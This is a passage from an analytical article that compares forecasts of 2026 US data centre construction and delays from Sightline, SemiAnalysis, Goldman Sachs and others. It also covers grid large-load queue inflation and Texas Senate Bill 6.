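| Arnold, for BloombergNEF | End of September 2025 | United States | Not stated | Not part of this count | 15.9 GW of IT power, due in any year | BloombergNEF |
| Goldman Sachs | May 2026 | United States | Not stated | 13.6 GW of additions in 2026 | Not given separately | Aterio |

BloombergNEF's 15.9 GW and Sightline's 5 GW can both be right. BloombergNEF included buildings due in 2027 and later, and its 831 sites worldwide averaged only 28 MW, so many of them would have been too small for Sightline's list. BloombergNEF's figure is for IT power, which corresponds to 19 to 22 GW of total facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

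About 12 GW of Sightline's 16 GW was in the United States. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported that about 5 GW of that was under construction, while Futurism's *Cancel Culture* (2026) reported a third, or 4 GW. For 2027, Sightline found 6.3 GW under construction out of 21.5 GW announced.

The forecasts of lateness are closer to each other than the totals are. Goldman expected about 40% of the capacity scheduled for the next year to open late, which matches SynMax's figure and the middle of Sightline's range. The two firms that published past rates of delay also reported similar figures. Sightline found that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 ran late, and Goldman found that 28% of data centres due within a year had historically missed their dates. These percentages cover different lists of projects, so the agreement could be partly luck.

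Goldman names shortages of equipment and labour as the most common causes of delay, and construction executives told the Financial Times that sites lacked electricians and pipe fitters. Power is another problem. A quarter of the projects on Sightline's 2026 list had not disclosed how they would get power, according to Latitude Media (2026). Only 3% of the data centres due that year planned to rely entirely on their own generation, although developers have announced many gas plants.

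### How "late" became "cancelled"

News sites changed Sightline's forecast as they repeated it. On 1 April Bloomberg used the firm's US figures in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. TechSpot (2026) applied the worldwide range of 30 to 50% to the United States alone and wrote that this share of data centres would be "delayed or canceled". The headline of TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* put cancellation first.

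Sightline Climate had found nine cancellations among the 777 projects it was tracking, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That is about 1%, though the true figure is probably higher because developers often drop a site quietly, or withdraw before a public vote and then apply somewhere else. But Sightline's findings did not suggest that half of the year's data centres would never open.

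The headline of *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026), published on 27 July, still used the top of the forecast range, but only for delays. The forecast was five months old by then.

### The same building sites, two shortfalls

The share being built depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose developers have announced eight 1 GW campuses, all due to open in the same year.

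| Campuses | At the start of the year | At the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | Buildings going up | Open |
| E | Buildings going up | Unfinished |
| F, G and H | No land, power or permits | No work begun |

One analyst counts only the campuses under construction at the start of the year. That gives 5 GW due and 4 GW delivered:

(5 − 4) ÷ 5 = 20% shortfall

Another analyst counts every announcement, so 8 GW was due:

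(8 − 4) ÷ 8 = 50% shortfall

Both analysts looked at the same sites and calculated correctly. The first figure is more useful to a utility that wants to know whether the buildings it can see will need power on schedule, and the second to a county official deciding how far to trust a developer's press release.

A tracker can also inflate the denominator by giving a whole campus the date of its first building. Cloudburst promised 50 MW in 2026 at its planned 1.2 GW campus in Texas, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found public estimates that dated all 1.2 GW to that year. A delay to the 50 MW would then look like a delay to 1.2 GW, which is 24 times as much. Tom's Hardware seems to have made the same mistake with Shackelford. It reported that all 1.4 GW would be delivered in the second half of 2026, but Vantage had promised only the first building by then.

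The meaning of "under construction" varies just as much. In early April, SynMax saw six cleared plots at Shackelford but signs of development on only one, which puts 140 MW of IT power under construction. Cleanview's count for the same month gives 420 MW if a building needs steel to qualify and 700 MW if it doesn't. A tracker that counts a whole campus once work starts would have listed 1,400 MW.

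CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026) reports that the research firm Wood Mackenzie found 241 GW of disclosed data centre capacity, 33% of it "under active development". That share is about 80 GW, five times BloombergNEF's figure for US construction. "Active development" presumably includes projects that are still seeking permits or power.

### SemiAnalysis's objection

On 18 June 2026, Knuhtsen and colleagues published a rebuttal of the claim that half of the year's US capacity would be late or cancelled. They accepted that some projects were running late but objected to Sightline's figures on two grounds.

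The first was that Sightline had missed most of the construction. SemiAnalysis said that the two biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction on sites they were building for themselves, and that other developers were building many more gigawatts. SemiAnalysis bases its count on a model trained on hundreds of thousands of satellite images. It published charts from the model but sells the site-by-site data, so outsiders cannot check which buildings it included. The comparison may also be uneven, because Sightline's 5 GW covers only capacity due in 2026, while a general count of construction would include buildings due in 2028.

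Sightline's list was probably incomplete. According to Latitude Media, Amazon, Meta, Vantage and the Stargate programme do not share their timelines, so a tracker that relies on published dates would have trouble assigning their buildings to a particular year. Sightline found the worst delays among smaller and newer companies. Its list probably left out many projects by experienced builders, and would therefore overstate delays across the market.

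Experienced companies also run late. QTS, one of the few developers that post the status of their projects, has announced nearly 5 GW since January 2024. About a quarter of that was still under construction in early 2026, although QTS had committed to opening it by the end of 2025.

SemiAnalysis's second objection was that speculative projects should never have been on a list for 2026. Going from buying land to delivering a data centre can take more than four years, so an unknown developer that promises in 2025 to open in 2026 is unlikely to succeed. In June 2025, for example, APR Energy announced a campus of up to 400 MW in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026. The company was still looking for a data centre developer and a customer, and a year later SemiAnalysis found no news of the project.

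This example illustrates the problem but does not show how large it is. APR's campus, Energy Abundance's Data City and Cloudburst's first phase together account for at most 750 MW. Sightline's US list for 2026 included about 7 GW that was not under construction, almost ten times as much. SemiAnalysis also did not show that Sightline had counted any of the three projects.

Neither Sightline nor SemiAnalysis expected most of the 11 GW of unstarted projects to open on time, so they disagree less about these projects than SemiAnalysis's tone suggests. Sightline wrote in February that this capacity could open in 2026 only with a dramatic acceleration, and SemiAnalysis expects such projects to open in 2028 or later. Sightline counts a project as late if it misses the developer's date, while SemiAnalysis ignores dates it never found believable.

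To show that its method works, SemiAnalysis reported that over six months its forecast for the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for the data centres that large cloud companies build for themselves and by less than 5% for those that developers rent out. This stability does not show that the forecast is accurate. SemiAnalysis also cited its prediction that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, which matched CoreWeave's own guidance, but in June that guidance was also a forecast.

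The paywalled part of the article covers another project that SemiAnalysis expects to be late, what the firm is watching in the second half of 2026, and which companies could benefit.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the dispute. Sightline publicised its forecast while launching a newsletter for the power industry, and its clients include the utilities Southern Company and NextEra. SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset to technology companies and investors. It dismissed rival estimates as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI tool had assembled them from press releases with little checking, but it did not show that Sightline works this way. Sightline uses AI to collect information but says its analysts select and edit the results.

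SemiAnalysis suggests that outsiders look at equipment orders. Some manufacturers have sold their main electrical products three to four years ahead, and buyers of on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. A developer that has paid such a deposit has much more to lose than one that has only issued a press release. If the developer cancels, the manufacturer can give its place to the next buyer, so a cancelled campus need not reduce the total amount of equipment installed.

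### Why large-load queues overstate demand

The largest totals come from large-load queues, the lists of big electricity users that have asked a utility or grid operator for a connection. SemiAnalysis counted over 500 GW in US queues in December 2025 and over 1,000 GW by June 2026. For comparison, BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) forecast that all US data centres would have 118 GW in 2030.

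One cause is duplication. Developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the most favourable site, according to Goldman Sachs. A company that needs 1 GW and applies for it in five places adds 5 GW to the queues. Rival developers can also request power for the same tenant. When OpenAI looked for five to ten Stargate campuses of at least 1 GW each, it reviewed roughly 800 proposals. If each proposal had led to a 1 GW request to a utility, the queues would have grown by about 800 GW to serve 5 to 10 GW of demand.

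Joining a queue has also been cheap compared with what a connection is worth. Some companies now sell or lease land that has a grid connection or will soon get one, so a speculator can profit from a successful application without building a data centre. Where the rules do not require site control, the applicant may have no right to the land.

The clearest example is Texas, where the main grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing more than 410 GW of large-load requests in April 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. That is nearly five times the state's record peak demand of about 85 GW.

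Data centres made up over 87% of the Texas requests, or about 357 GW. SemiAnalysis considers 311 GW of data centre demand in the state "phantom", meaning it does not expect anyone to build it. If all of that is in ERCOT's queue, about 46 GW of more credible data centre requests remain. That is a small part of the queue but more than half of the state's record peak demand. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than about 10 GW of new data centre demand in a year, so even the more credible requests would take years to connect.

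### What Texas Senate Bill 6 filters out

Senate Bill 6 addresses several of these causes. Anyone seeking a new connection of 75 MW or more must demonstrate site control and pay at least $100,000 for a study of how the connection would affect the grid. The applicant must also disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas and accept terms that let the grid operator cut its power in an emergency.

The site control rule should remove applicants with no land. The $100,000 fee is a weaker test, because it would deter a casual applicant but not a speculator with investors. By Cleanview's estimate of revenue per megawatt, a 1 GW campus would earn that much in about five minutes. Under the disclosure rule, a developer can still apply in Texas and Ohio for the same project without telling the Texas utility about the Ohio application.

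Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative applications began to slow after the law introduced these requirements, but the backlog remained, with the queue above 410 GW in April 2026. In November, BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) described such minimum requirements as easy to impose and easy for applicants to meet. It found no evidence so far that Texas's "Batch Zero" process, which studies many connection requests together, had helped. A stricter approach is to make applicants commit capital as they move through the queue, so that holding a place for a doubtful project becomes expensive.

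Successfully filtering out phantom requests would make the headlines look worse for a while, even if construction did not slow at all. If Texas removed 311 GW of these requests, someone could truthfully report that most of the state's planned data centre capacity had disappeared.

### What came online in 2026

The latest national count is from a Goldman Sachs note of 24 November, reported in 东方财富网's *海外研选日报1125* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research. Goldman found that US data centre capacity at the end of October was 12 GW higher than a year earlier. It expected 18 GW to be added in all of 2026, up from 10 GW in 2025.

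The 12 GW includes capacity added in the last two months of 2025. If the 10 GW added in 2025 arrived at a steady pace, about 1.7 GW of the 12 GW came online in those two months, leaving roughly 10 GW for January to October 2026. Business Standard's *US data centre boom through 2028 will lift power, gas demand* (2026) reports another figure from the same note, that capacity had grown by nearly 30% in the year to date. Goldman's forecasts imply a total of about 46 GW at the end of 2025, so growth of nearly 30% would be almost 14 GW, which is higher than the first estimate.

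Between 10 and 14 GW of data centre capacity probably opened in the first ten months of the year. To reach the 18 GW that Goldman expects, developers would have to add another 4 to 8 GW in November and December, which is at least 1.4 times the earlier monthly pace. The final figure could easily be lower.

| Forecast | What it implied for 2026 | How it looks in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline Climate, February | 8 to 11 GW opening on time worldwide | Too low for the whole market, possibly right for the projects on its list |
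| Jefferies | 12 GW under construction and able to open in the United States | A third too low if Goldman's 18 GW is right |
| SynMax, spring | About 40% of US projects over three months late | National totals cannot test it |
| Goldman Sachs, May | 13.6 GW opening in the United States | Probably too low |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues, June | Little change from SemiAnalysis's earlier forecast | Right that construction was continuing, but the site forecasts are not public |

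In May, Goldman Sachs described its 13.6 GW as "scheduled", but that figure apparently already allowed for delays. The bank reported 2.2 GW for the first quarter and forecast 11.5 GW for the rest of the year after adjusting for delays, which adds up to almost the same total. Its November forecast of 18 GW is about a third higher. Better data on existing sites may explain part of the increase, because Goldman's figure for 2025 also rose from 8.5 GW to 10 GW between the two notes.

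If 30 to 50% of Sightline's 16 GW ran late, 8 to 11 GW would open on time worldwide. The United States alone had probably added that much by October. Large data centres take at least a year to build, so most of this capacity must already have been under construction in February, when Sightline counted only 5 GW under construction. This supports SemiAnalysis's complaint that Sightline's list missed a lot of construction. Sightline's count for 2025 also looks low. It counted nearly 6 GW opening worldwide, according to Axios, while Goldman counted 10 GW in the United States and Jefferies counted 8.9 GW, according to BTW Media's *AI demand outruns data centre delivery*.

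Sightline could still be right about the projects it did track. Goldman expects US additions to grow by 80% in 2026. If the capacity on Sightline's list grew at the same rate, it would rise from 6 GW to about 11 GW, roughly a third less than the 16 GW planned. That would be near the optimistic end of Sightline's range. The calculation is rough because it applies US growth to a worldwide list.

Even a precise national total would not show how many projects were late. A building due in 2025 that opens in 2026 counts toward the 2026 total, so additions can reach a record even in a year when many developers miss their dates. To judge the accuracy of Sightline and SynMax properly, someone would have to compare each listed project's opening date with its original due date.

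The evidence so far supports SynMax's forecast for Shackelford. In the spring, SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but that 2027 was more realistic. OpenAI told the Financial Times that its building programme was on schedule, and Oracle said each of its data centres for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". The state filing for the first building now gives a completion date of February 2027.

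### How firm the plans for 2027 and 2028 are

Goldman expects the US to add 28 GW of capacity in 2027, down from the 36.3 GW it forecast in May, and 52 GW in 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts 38 GW for 2027. Construction has not started on about half of the capacity due in 2028, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2028数据中心电力需求激增近三倍* (2026). Jefferies found no substantial construction on as much as 80% of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028.

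If all 52 GW in Goldman's forecast opened on time, the United States would have about 144 GW of data centres at the end of 2028. If half of it opened late, the total would be 118 GW, which is what BloombergNEF forecasts for 2030. BloombergNEF is more cautious mainly because of energy supply. Unless the grid starts connecting data centres faster than its record of 10 GW a year, developers would need 48 GW of on-site gas generation by 2035 to meet even BloombergNEF's forecast. They have announced 124 GW of it, but BloombergNEF could find target dates for only 56% of that capacity.

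Companies that have never built a data centre announced 52 of the 100 largest US projects, and those 52 total 87 GW. Among the 100 projects, the typical campus is now 8.7 times as large as anything its developer has previously delivered, up from 2.1 times in 2015.

Inexperienced developers are slower mainly before construction starts. BloombergNEF finds that the four largest cloud companies take about 5.3 years to develop a data centre, compared with 8.4 years for other developers. Almost all of the difference comes from preparation, which takes the cloud companies 3 years and the others 5.7. An inexperienced company that announced a campus in 2026 for opening in 2028 would therefore have to finish preparation several years faster than usual. A campus already under construction is much more likely to open near its planned date.
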